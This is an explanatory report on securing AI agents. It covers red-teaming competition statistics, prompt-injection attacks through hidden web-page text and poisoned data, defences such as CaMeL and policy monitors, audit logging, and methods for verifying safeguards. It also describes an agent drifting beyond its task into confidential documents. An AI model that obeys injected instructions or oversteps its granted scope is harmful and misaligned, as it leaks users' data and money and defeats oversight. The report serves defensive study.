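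Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded. Attempts succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). Even so, participants beat Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that at least one attack succeeded against every model. One family of almost identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had beaten Opus also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, so an attacker who develops attacks against the hardest target can often reuse them on the others.

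These percentages don't measure the chance that an ordinary web page will hijack an agent. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, which a real attacker would usually have to guess. But each attack had only one turn to work, while a real attacker who fails can try again. The UK's AI Security Institute built a benchmark from a selection of high-impact attacks in its earlier competition and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts.

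The models have improved since. System cards, the reports developers publish on a new model's tests, now often include prompt injection. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, lists Gray Swan's injection tests among the outside checks on the model before release. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But those attacks are old, and nobody had adapted them to the new models.

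Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 16 cooperating AI agents write new attacks, with up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, the attacks succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. The weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 150 attempts, so a model that looks secure today may not be once a stronger attacker is released. Attacks succeeded in 99 scenarios against each of three models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

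The test favoured the attackers in two ways. They only had to trigger a harmless, irrelevant tool call, so a model's tendency to refuse harmful actions didn't protect it, and the researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model. In a smaller trial with those defences on, a similar attack on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. Better models and classifiers reduce the number of attacks that reach the payment software, but that software still needs a limit of its own.

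### Separating the plan from untrusted text

A policy engine checks a tool call after the model has chosen it, and by then the hotel page may already have influenced the choice. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the choice. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

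1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request but no outside content, and writes the whole plan as a short computer program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from a web page or email, the interpreter gives the text to a "quarantined" model. That model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a price.
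4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against security policies and allows or refuses the call.

For the hotel trip, the program would find the dates in the mailbox, search for hotels, extract their prices, book the cheapest suitable room and pay for it. The white paragraph reaches only the quarantined model. No line of the program forwards mail, so the email theft fails even if no model recognises the attack.

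The agent can still pay the wrong deposit amount or send it to the wrong account. If the program includes a line that pays whatever deposit the hotel asks for, both details come from the web page. CaMeL's policies can forbid payments to accounts that come from web pages, but this would also block payments to honest hotels that publish their payment details there.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) examines attacks that plant false data rather than instructions. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an unprotected agent. Separating the two models cut that to 25.0%, and adding CaMeL's normal data tracking only reduced it to 23.1%. A strict mode, which also tracks how untrusted data indirectly influences the agent's choices, stopped every attack. The experiment used precise policies written for a test environment, and writing complete ones for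 a real business is much harder.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in the original tests on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL nearly eliminated attacks with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares an adapted version of CaMeL on the same test set with two systems that keep the normal agent loop, Progent and SecureClaw itself. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the other two systems each completed 59. Progent let through at least 20 attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also found that CaMeL's policies blocked every attack while usefulness fell sharply. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model.

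Some of this variation probably comes from the models and from how each team adapted CaMeL, which rival designers had little reason to tune. The privileged model has to plan every step without seeing the data, so the results depend heavily on how well it plans. The loss in completed tasks may therefore shrink as models improve. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports near-perfect security for a newer design, Randori, which completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent.

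Some user requests defeat the separation under any design. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In the LLMbda tests, with policies turned off, CaMeL's privileged model did as the user asked and wrote a program that carried out any instructions in the file, which gave control back to the attacker.

Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect because the plan has to allow for every pop-up and layout. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write programs with about 40 branches each, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. Their agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer tasks. An attacker could no longer add steps to the plan, but could still use a fake cookie notice to steer the agent down an existing branch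 to a malicious site.

The protection can also fail when one agent instructs another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An attacker's instruction in the applicant database passed through the first two agents as data, but the third received it as part of its orders and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The fix reduced the number of completed tasks, but only modestly for the strongest models.

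### Harmful sequences, broad tasks and tired approvers

Checking one call at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. Kurakin and colleagues mention an example from earlier research in which listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine administrative tasks but together amount to a ransomware attack. AARM keeps a history of actions to deal with such sequences. The history only helps if somebody has thought of the sequence and written a rule for it, or if the actions stray visibly from what the user asked.

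CaMeL's plan offers another way, because the software can inspect the entire program before anything happens. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a map of every path it could take, and then check the map against rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. One of their rules is:

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

It means that whenever any path through the plan sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. A plan to pay an account named on the hotel page would fail the check before the assistant opened its first email. The checker would then return the offending path so that the model could revise the plan, perhaps by adding a step that asks the user. Rules can also require a later event, such as a booking after every deposit, which a check on the deposit alone can't establish. The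 method rejects some safe plans because it has to simplify loops. It also requires an agent that writes its plan in advance, whereas the ordinary agent loop chooses one step at a time.

Permissions are a harder problem because a broad task justifies broad access. An agent asked to "book a hotel in Lisbon" can be given a narrow credential, but one asked to "sort out my travel for the spring" needs to use the calendar and mailbox, make several payments and probably message strangers. A default-deny list that allows all of that blocks very little. Providers can split such a job into smaller tasks, each with its own credentials, but then a model or a person has to decide where each task ends, and a model that has read the hotel page is unreliable for that decision.

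Agents also widen their tasks when no attacker is involved. In Errico's example, a user asks for help preparing for a client meeting. The agent reads the client's emails, notices a remark about a competitor's prices, looks up the competitor and finally opens confidential strategy documents. Each step has a plausible reason, and the agent may have permission for all of them.

Human approval can help with these problems because a person can judge what no rule anticipates, but people who see too many requests may approve them without reading. If a company's staff take 300 trips a month and the assistant asks for approval five times on each, they will see 1,500 screens, of which perhaps one is fraudulent. Errico also warns of this risk, though AARM does not measure how quickly people stop reading. Asking only about irreversible actions and grouping similar requests both reduce the number of screens.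 The competition shows the limit of that approach, because an agent that marks the wrong email as read can lose its user a contract, and no company would want an approval screen for every email.

An attacker can target the approval itself. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts or showed the user a different action from the one that would follow. The approval screen should therefore take the payee and amount from the pending tool call, and never from the model's description of it. The travel assistant's user would then see €150 going to an account that doesn't match the hotel's name. The model's summary of the same payment might read "confirm your room deposit", which most people would approve.

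## Recording what an agent did for later audit

A user who approves "confirm your room deposit" may discover that it was fraudulent only when the hotel says it never received the money. By then the payment has gone through, and what the employer, the bank and the provider can still do depends on what the assistant's software recorded at the time.

### What a useful record contains

An investigator needs to trace each action from the person who requested it to its effect. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) specifies 18 fields for every event, many of them codes for software to check. In plainer form, the travel assistant's entry for the email theft might look like this.

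| Part of the record | Entry 14 | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time and task | 12 November 2026, 10:42:07; task 2207, "hotel near the Lisbon conference, under €200 a night" | Which job the action belonged to |
| Agent | Travel assistant, version 4.2, running copy 7f3a | Which software acted, and which copy of it |
| Acting for | Employee 3318, under the employer's account | Whose request it was |
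| Authority | Token for this task: search mail, send mail, pay up to €600; expires 11:30 | Which permissions were in force |
| Inputs | The request; the organiser's email (entry 3); three hotel pages (entries 8, 9 and 11), with stored copies | What the model had read |
| Tool call | Send mail to the "verification" address (recorded in full) with 12 messages attached, listed by number | What left the mailbox, and where it went |
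| Policy decision | Allowed under rule 6, "assistant may send mail" | Why the software let the call through |
| Human approval | None; rule 6 requires none | Whether anybody could have stopped it |
| Result | Mail service accepted the message at 10:42:08 | Whether the attempt succeeded |

With this entry, the employer can warn the people whose messages leaked, and the provider can see that rule 6 was too loose. An entry that said only "mail sent, 10:42" would not give either of them enough information to do this.

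The inputs are the hardest part to interpret because they show what was in the model's context but not which item prompted the call. An investigator could open the stored copy of the third page, find the white paragraph and match the address in it to the recipient. That would be strong circumstantial evidence that the paragraph prompted the call. Rerunning the task several times with and without the paragraph would give stronger evidence, provided the software had kept all the other inputs.

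When a user approves an action, the record should include the screen as the user saw it and how long the user took to answer. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, warns that people who click "allow" by reflex undermine the accountability that approval was meant to provide. An approval half a second after the screen appeared suggests that the user clicked by reflex.

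### How tamper evidence works

A provider facing a claim has a motive to edit its own log, and so does an attacker who has broken in. Tamper evidence doesn't prevent edits, but it allows other people to detect them. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the text. The software computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

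hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Every fingerprint therefore depends on the whole history up to that point. In a toy version, the starting value is 5, and each entry's fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the number in the entry and keeping the last three digits. Suppose somebody changes the number of stolen emails from 12 to 2.

| Entry | Number recorded | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
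|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hotel pages read | 3 | 038 | 038 |
| 2. Emails forwarded | 12, changed to 2 | 278 | 268 |
| 3. Deposit paid, in euros | 150 | 096 | 026 |

Anyone who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch at entry 2 and every later entry. The toy rule is easy to cheat, since also changing the deposit to €220 brings the last fingerprint back to 096. Cryptographers design real hash functions so that nobody can find such a substitute in practice.

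The chain doesn't reveal an edit if the person editing the log can also recompute all the later fingerprints. One precaution is to have a separate recorder sign each entry with a key that the agent and its operators can't use. Another is to send the latest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals. If the employer's auditor received 096 on the day, the provider can't later present a chain that ends in 026 without the auditor being able to see the mismatch. The outside copy also exposes anyone who deletes the last few entries, which would otherwise leave a chain that looks valid.

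Neither precaution proves that the record is complete. If a script sends mail without going through the logging software, there is no entry, and every fingerprint still matches. Rhodes and Kang therefore treat completeness as an assumption about the deployment. Their main theorem limits an attacker's chance of getting a record accepted when the real execution broke one of the system's guarantees:

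P(accepted despite a violation) ≤ negligible + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

The negligible term covers forged signatures and broken hashes. Stronger cryptography doesn't reduce the other three terms, which are the chances that an action went unrecorded (ε₁), that an input affecting the result was not declared (ε₂), and that the recorder's clock ran out of order (ε₃).

A company can reduce ε₁ by giving only one component the credentials to act and requiring it to get a signed receipt from the log before each action. The travel assistant's mail and payment services would then refuse requests from anywhere else. If the mailbox password leaked, however, anyone who had it could send mail without getting a receipt.

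### Observing an action and proving it was permitted

Tracing tools such as OpenTelemetry record what software did so that engineers can debug it. Rhodes and Kang want a record that also lets an outsider check whether each action had permission at the time. Their record has three parts. A "contract" states who authorised the task, which actions it allows, which rules apply and when it expires. An event log holds the chained entries. A replay file holds what is needed to run the task again, including software versions, tool definitions and captured web pages. A checker accepts the record if it is well formed and meets five conditions:

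1. The task began with a signed approval under a contract that was still valid.
2. Every action with a lasting or outside effect points to a signed decision that allowed it.
3. No such effect followed from a refused request.
4. The chain and its signatures are intact.
5. The recorded inputs and settings match the replay file.

If a thief copies the assistant's mail token and uses it to send a message, the message looks like any other in an ordinary trace. Under Rhodes and Kang's scheme, it fails the second condition because it isn't linked to a decision, provided it reached the log. Rhodes and Kang, who work at the company AlphaBitCore, ran 10,000 trials with actions that bypassed the permission check and 10,000 with altered records. Their prototype rejected all of them and accepted every untouched record. They note that this confirms that the mechanism works as designed. The trials did not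 include attackers who can forge a signature, so the results don't show whether the scheme would detect them.

The hotel theft would meet all five conditions. The contract allowed the assistant to send mail, the software approved the call under rule 6, and the log recorded it accurately. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that if a contract authorises harmful actions, the records of those actions will still be valid. The checker proves only that the action complied with the written rules, which may differ greatly from what the user wanted.

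### Who acted, and on whose authority

People often give an agent their own password. If an employee's agent then forwards 12 emails, the mail service records that she forwarded them herself. She can't show that the agent did it, and an employee who did leak emails could blame the agent.

To close this gap, NIST recommends giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system operating them. The mail service would then record "travel assistant, for employee 3318". Companies can already do much of this with OAuth 2.0, which lets a user grant limited access without sharing a password, and SPIFFE, which gives programs their own identities. Consumer agents are harder to identify, because a shop or bank doesn't control the agent's identity and may not be able to tell it from a human customer. NIST had announced that the next post in its series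 would cover the identity and authorisation principles that a durable agent design needs, and it continued the series in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

Practice is well behind this advice. The US government has no unified system for establishing AI agents' identities across its agencies, according to Doug Cossa, an intelligence official quoted in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

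An identifier can refer to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) describes a recent discussion of this difference at the IETF, which writes technical standards for the internet. Entry 14 records both the version and the instance. If version 4.2 is at fault, every customer has the problem, whereas a fault in copy 7f3a alone suggests that somebody tampered with one machine. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) proposes a short-lived, unique identity for each agent, since agents may exist only briefly and serve many users at once. The log must then preserve the link between that identity and the user after the identity expires.

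Delegation makes responsibility harder to trace. Suppose the assistant gives the hotel search to a second agent, which reads the poisoned page and reports that holding the rate requires the guest's correspondence. The first agent then sends the emails. A log of tool calls would point to the first agent, although the second was the one deceived. The record therefore needs to include the messages between agents and the permissions each agent passed on. NIST mentions an emerging specification, Transaction Tokens, meant to carry this information from agent to agent so that permissions narrow each time a task is delegated.

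The audit trail may still break at the company's boundary. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a NIST project on these problems. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project covers the origin of prompts and data but not, for now, outside agents from untrusted sources. It would exclude, for example, a booking agent run by an unknown hotel.

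Even an unbroken chain doesn't settle who should pay. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's summary of comments to NIST, the Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, wants logs that let organisations assign responsibility and distinguish human intent from what the agent did. Entry 14 does that by showing that the employee asked only for a hotel, the employer gave access to the whole mailbox, and the provider's rule allowed mail to any address. A contract or court would still have to divide the loss among them.

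### What an audit can and cannot repair

Reconstructing the attack lets the employer withdraw the assistant's token, warn the organiser and ask the bank to recall the €150 before the thief moves it. The provider can search other customers' records for the same page and change rule 6 for everyone, which can protect them from the same attack. Regulators could do the same across providers if the records used common fields.

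Logs also deter some people. An employee or provider who knows that an outsider holds the log's fingerprints has less reason to cheat. A stranger who plants text on a hotel page has little to fear from the employer's log, which can trace the text only to an anonymous address. Logs would not deter a hijacked model either.

Once a thief has read stolen emails, even the most complete record only lets the employer assess how bad the loss is. An audit a month later may also come too late to recover stolen money. A log is therefore most useful for actions that somebody can reverse, or for attacks that are likely to recur.

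### Evidence from a regulated lender

There is little published evidence on how well agent logs work outside laboratories. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) give the most detailed account in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*. They helped deploy agents that check the identities of applicants for a US consumer credit product. Financial supervisors, including the US brokerage regulator FINRA, have begun to set expectations for agent records. US lenders must also give rejected applicants accurate reasons, so the lender in this deployment needed to trace each outcome to the factors behind it.

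The earlier process combined automated rules with human reviewers, who left unstructured notes in several systems. Some of those cases could not be reconstructed at all. The agents' first logs were good enough for debugging but didn't include the lender's case number, so an auditor who started from a rejected applicant couldn't reliably find the tool calls behind the decision. The team fixed this by making every tool accept and pass on the case number, which meant changing and retesting each one. Internal auditors could then use the number to reconstruct the full chain of calls for any case. The work required for a search now depends on the number of events in the case, not the size of the whole log.

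The lender would arguably have met ETSI's logging clause even before the repair, when the log was nearly useless for its legal purpose. Specifying the case number before anybody built the tools would have been cheaper.

In the other failure, the agents kept applying an old policy because its replacement was still awaiting human sign-off. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score. Internal audit found the mistake, which the system's own monitoring had missed. The lender now records which version of the policy was used in each case. The paper is inconsistent about the sign-off step, describing it as both the cause of the delay and part of the remedy.

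Guda and colleagues also prove that their software marks a record complete exactly when five control conditions hold, provided that every tool call passes through the logging gate and several other assumptions are true. They consider calls that bypass the gate the main practical danger, and Rhodes and Kang's ε₁ represents the same weakness. A record can also be complete even if the decision it documents was wrong.

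The study covers one deployment, described by consultants who worked on it, and the underlying audit records are confidential. It does not give the number of cases auditors examined or failed to reconstruct. It is good evidence that logs can fail in ways a laboratory test would miss, but weaker evidence that the repaired logs work as well as the consultants report.

### Privacy, cost and records nobody reads

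An agent's log can reveal far more than a browsing history can. In Flanagan's example, a browsing history shows that someone visited several airline sites, while an agent's log shows that they asked for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If the employer supplied the travel assistant, that request would be in the employer's own log. Identifiers that let separate services link their records would increase this privacy risk.

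Part of the answer is to give each party only the information it needs. As Flanagan notes, a service can establish that an agent has authority without knowing who granted it. The hotel needs proof that the assistant may pay, but only the employer needs a log connecting the payment to employee 3318. The provider can also keep personal content in a separate store and put only its fingerprint in the chain. When the retention period ends, the provider can delete the content, and the chain can still be verified. But nobody can find the white paragraph once the stored hotel page is deleted, so the period has to be long enough for fraud to be discovered. EU law sets a minimum period for some systems. Short, guessable details such as an email address need more protection than a plain fingerprint, because anyone can fingerprint a list of likely addresses and look for a match.

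Storage cost is a weak argument against keeping these records. In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, a typical record of eight events was about 1.1 KB after compression, so 10,000 tasks a day for 30 days would need about 330 MB. Saving web pages and other inputs could increase that by a factor of 10 to 100, to between 3 and 33 GB, which would still fit on a cheap memory stick. Recording and checking permissions added about 2.7 milliseconds per task. These figures come from one machine, and a coding agent that reads thousands of files would need much more space.

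Theft is a more serious concern because a log with full inputs may contain the same emails the attacker wanted. NIST also warns that companies often leave access keys and tokens unprotected in logs, where a thief could use them to act as the agent. Entry 14 avoids both problems because it lists the stolen messages by number and describes the token's permissions without copying the token. The stored hotel pages and emails still need encryption and their own access controls, and the assistant should not have permission to read or delete them.

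Some developers also log the model's explanation of its action. The assistant might explain the theft as "sent the documents required to hold the rate", which is what the attacker wanted it to believe. Guda and colleagues point out that in lending, an injected value could change a decision so that the lender's stated reasons are no longer the real ones, and the lender may already have sent the rejection letter. They propose comparing the recorded factors with those the policy requires. This would expose some attacks, but not an injection whose result is consistent with the policy. An explanation may give an investigator a lead, but the tool call, the inputs and the policy decision are better evidence because ordinary software records them.

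Even a perfect log is no help if nobody reads it, and the ETSI standard recommends but does not require that operators analyse their logs. Software can do some of this work. In Guda and colleagues' design, it reconstructs the evidence for each case before releasing the decision, and sends the case to a human if anything is missing. This check would catch a lost entry or an unapproved tool, but it would not have caught the outdated credit policy, because the old version was still the approved one. Finding that error required someone to compare the agents' decisions with what the compliance team had decided.

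## Verifying that the safeguards work

An inspector who asked only whether the lender's agents checked applications against a policy would have passed them, even though the policy was outdated. A useful inspection has to start from a more precise claim, because a safeguard can exist but be misconfigured, or be configured correctly and still fail against an unexpected attack.

### Four claims and how to check them

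Each of the four claims below needs its own method. The examples use the payment block from the draft clause for the travel assistant.

| Claim | Method | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard is present | Inspection of code, settings and design documents | Find the code that holds payments for approval, and confirm that every route to the card service goes through it | Somebody may have switched it off |
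| It is correctly configured | Configuration test, using requests with known right answers | Request payments to approved and unapproved payees | The tester may have missed a type of payment |
| It stops known attacks | Benchmark, a fixed set of attacks | Run the assistant on 300 web pages with hidden instructions | Attackers can write new pages |
| It stops attackers who adapt | Red-teaming, in which skilled people or software attack the system and learn from each failure | Give testers a month to get money to an unapproved account by any route | A better or more patient attacker may succeed |

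How useful each method is depends on the safeguard. Inspection and a configuration test show most of what a buyer needs to know about the payment block, because the block works the same way whatever the hotel page contains. They show very little about a classifier that screens web pages for attacks, because it can be installed and switched on and still miss the white paragraph.

ETSI's EN 304 223 requires developers to test every system they release "as part of a security assessment process". It doesn't specify what the tests must show, so a developer could conform with either a month of red-teaming or an afternoon of benchmarking.

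### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a tester shows the assistant 300 hostile pages and none of them hijacks it. Let *p* be the chance that a hostile page succeeds. If that chance is the same in every trial and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

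The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 300 trials the bound is 0.99%, so if a company's assistants open 10,000 hostile pages a month, a perfect test score is still compatible with about 100 compromises in that month.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on success rate | Possible compromises per 10,000 hostile pages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,589 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
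| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero. But an assistant that fails on 1% of hostile pages has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If its provider can retake the test with new pages 14 times, it has roughly an even chance of at least one run without failures to show customers. A standard should therefore fix the number of trials in advance and require the provider to report every run. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

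The draft clause for the travel assistant has a tester send 100 payment requests that the approval software must block. If it blocks all 100, the failure rate could still be as high as 3% by this formula, but the formula is meant for components whose behaviour varies, such as models. Ordinary software normally gives the same answer to the same request, so the tester needs to cover every kind of request rather than draw a large sample. If the tester has also read the code and found only one route to the card service, 100 requests are plenty.

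### Why adaptive attackers break the calculation

The 3/n bound also assumes that the test attacks are a fair sample of the attacks the assistant will face in use. An adaptive attacker chooses each attempt based on previous failures, so the trials aren't independent and the chance of success can rise over time. Once a page works, the attacker can copy its text to their other pages. The company in the example might then have no compromises for three months and thousands in the fourth, and the test average would not have predicted either figure.

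Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to published defences and showed that the gap can be very large. Benchmarks can also contain less variety than their size suggests. If a tester produces 300 pages by rewording the same paragraph of white text, they have mostly tested one idea, and the number of distinct techniques would be a better guide to *n* than the number of pages.

Red-teaming can establish how much effort an attack took, or how much effort failed, but it doesn't produce a better failure rate. Buyers can compare products using results such as "Four testers with access to the source code spent 200 hours and could not move any money." A standard could set minimums for the testers' hours, skills and access to the system. Results become weaker evidence with age because future attackers will have better tools.

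### Checking rules while the agent runs

Tests before release can only sample what an agent might do. Runtime verification checks what it actually does, by comparing each event with formal rules as the agent works. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, apply this to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Their system, C-Trace, works as follows:

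1. It intercepts every message and tool call and adds it to a sequence of events. Consents and requests for deletion are events too.
2. It labels each event with the kinds of personal data it carries, such as an email address, and the purposes it serves, such as support or marketing.
3. It checks the new event, together with everything before it, against four rules.
4. It lets the event through, removes the offending data, or blocks the event. Blocked events stay in a separate log for auditors.

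| GDPR principle | Rule | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Where a purpose needs consent, the record of consent must come before any use of the data | Sending a marketing email to a customer who never opted in |
| Purpose limitation | Every purpose must be on the declared list | Exporting a customer's address for analytics that nobody declared |
| Data minimisation | A tool call may carry only the data that its purposes need | Adding a date of birth and government ID number to a refund request |
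| Right to erasure | After a person's data is deleted, no later event may disclose that person's details | Reading back a deleted address |

In logical notation, the erasure rule is:

∀i, j: eᵢ = Erasure(s) ∧ j > i ⇒ ¬discloses(eⱼ, s)

That is, if event *i* erases person *s*, no later event *j* may disclose *s*. A filter that looks at one message at a time can't apply this rule, because reading an address back to a customer is a violation only if an earlier event erased that customer. The monitor can also act as soon as a rule is broken, since nothing later can make the event compliant.

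C-Trace accepts consent only from the application's own records, such as an opt-in box. If a user types "I already consented to marketing yesterday", the monitor still blocks the email. The payment block in the draft clause would likewise ignore a hotel page's claim of approval.

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents running on gpt-4o-mini. They adapted a shopping assistant and an airline assistant from OpenAI's published examples, modelled a medical records agent on a Stanford benchmark, and wrote a bank onboarding agent themselves. Each agent faced 400 attack dialogues. Half were rewordings of a few seed requests, and the other half opened with prompts from public collections of attacks. The researchers kept the agents from refusing requests, because refusals by the model would have made the monitor look better than it was.

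The table compares C-Trace with Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal data, and with no monitor. The last two columns show what happened when the researchers deliberately corrupted C-Trace's data labels.

| Agent | Violations in 400 dialogues, no monitor | With Presidio | With C-Trace and perfect labels | Highest share missed for any attack type, 10% of labels missing | Honest requests flagged, labels wrongly added at a 10% rate |
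|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 299 | 212 | 0 | 5% | 16% |
| Airline | 238 | 146 | 0 | 7% | 8% |
| Medical records | 248 | 201 | 0 | 12% | 2% |
| Bank onboarding | 248 | 205 | 0 | 10% | 0% |

Presidio caught many attempts to collect unnecessary data but let through nearly all the consent violations, because it keeps no history. A simpler keyword filter blocked 98% of ordinary requests to the bank agent, which has to collect identity data to do its job.

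The zeros are weaker evidence than they appear, because with perfect labels the monitor catches every violation almost by construction. The result mainly confirms that the rules work as intended. A separate program decided whether each attack had succeeded, but it read the same event record and policy as the monitor. Kahani and colleagues also gave a language model the text of the GDPR and asked it to judge 251 of the violations. Its judgments matched the program's in 88% of these cases overall, but in only 71% of the consent cases. The researchers accept that their rules are one reasonable reading of the law. A company that installs such a monitor is enforcing that reading, and a court might prefer another.

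The data labels are the weak point in practice. When half of them were missing, as many as 60% of violations of one kind got through. Only the purpose rule was unaffected, since it doesn't use them. The experiment assigned labels using text patterns as a stand-in for a real classifier. Kahani and colleagues suggest blocking an event when its label is unclear, though this would also block legitimate requests more often.

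The study fixed all its attacks in advance, so it is evidence about known attacks only. C-Trace blocked all 299 violations by the shopping agent. If the trials were independent, the 3/n formula would put an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of missed violations, but they were far from independent because each group of 50 dialogues from the public collections reused just 32 prompts. An adaptive attacker could also try to disguise data from the labeller, for example by spelling out an ID number in words. Kahani and colleagues leave such attackers to future work.

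The researchers also wrote the policy in Rego, a language for access rules, so that an outside auditor can rerun it on a stored record with standard software. The Rego version agreed with the live monitor on all 720 records they compared. The auditor doesn't have to trust the provider's monitor, but still has to trust the labels. Checking the rules took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, so speed is not a problem.

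### What a formal proof can cover

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has some property for every possible input, so there is no need to sample inputs. It requires an exact statement of the property. "The assistant has no access to the mailbox" is exact enough, but nobody has a formal definition of what counts as a mistake in "The assistant never mistakes a web page's text for an instruction."

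Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, therefore tries to prove things only about permissions and the software around the model. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. Each skill lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network, and the aim is to prove that it can never use any others:

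capabilities used ⊆ capabilities declared

Metere treats the model as an adversary that may request anything at any time, and combines three methods to contain it.

**Static analysis** uses a program to work out every effect each script could have, without running the script. The program overestimates where it can't determine the effects exactly. If a script can generate and run new code, the program has to treat every effect as possible, and the proof fails.

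Refinement types restrict the model's requests. A refinement type is a data type with a condition attached, in this case that the requested capability is on the skill's list. The function that passes requests to tools accepts only requests of this type. Someone still has to check that there is no other route to the tools.

**Bounded model checking** checks every sequence of requests up to a set length for one that changes something without an approved entry in the log. With ten declared capabilities and one symbol for everything undeclared, there are 11⁸ (about 214 million) sequences of eight requests, few enough for a computer to check them all.

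The skill's author ships the evidence with the skill, but the agent's software repeats the checks before loading the skill. If anyone has changed a script since the proof was produced, the results no longer match and the skill loses its verified status.

Suppose the travel assistant runs its hotel search as a separate skill that declares only web access. A proof of this kind would rule out that skill reading the mailbox, whatever the hotel page contains. But the assistant as a whole has to declare access to mail and payments, so a proof about the whole assistant would still hold even if the hotel attack succeeded. Metere also lists harms that the method does not prevent. The model can reveal secrets in an ordinary message to the user, conditions can change between approval and action, and an attacker can trick a person into approving something.

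The argument has problems even within these limits. Metere counts a capability as "used" even if the software refused the request, and no outside software can stop a model from making a forbidden request. The methods support a narrower conclusion, that undeclared capabilities never take effect, which is what a buyer would care about. The published code also does less than the theory requires. It scans scripts for known patterns and could miss a disguised command, whereas the theorem assumes an analysis that misses nothing. Its search tries every sequence, which is practical for eight requests but impossible for the hundred or so that Metere gives as the typical interval between the software's own checks.

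Metere's framework also requires human approval for every irreversible action by an unverified skill, and relaxes this requirement at higher levels of verification. Relaxing it would be a mistake for the travel assistant's payments, because the proof shows only that the assistant is allowed to pay, not that the account belongs to the hotel.

### Who does the checking

The provider can test a product most easily because it already has the code and can run the tests after every change. But it loses sales if the product fails those tests. Customers want to find the faults but often can't see inside the product. EN 304 223 makes their testing needlessly harder. It requires the deployer to test a system before use with the developer's support, but only recommends that the developer share its own test findings.

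An accredited body, whose competence an official accreditor has confirmed, is more independent than the provider. But the provider usually chooses and pays it, and can switch to a more lenient competitor next time. Some assessors also sell advice on building the safeguards they later assess. A law could reduce these conflicts by having the authority assign the assessor and banning firms from both advising and assessing the same client. A regulator has no client to please and can have legal power to demand the code, but it has to recruit from the same small group of specialists.

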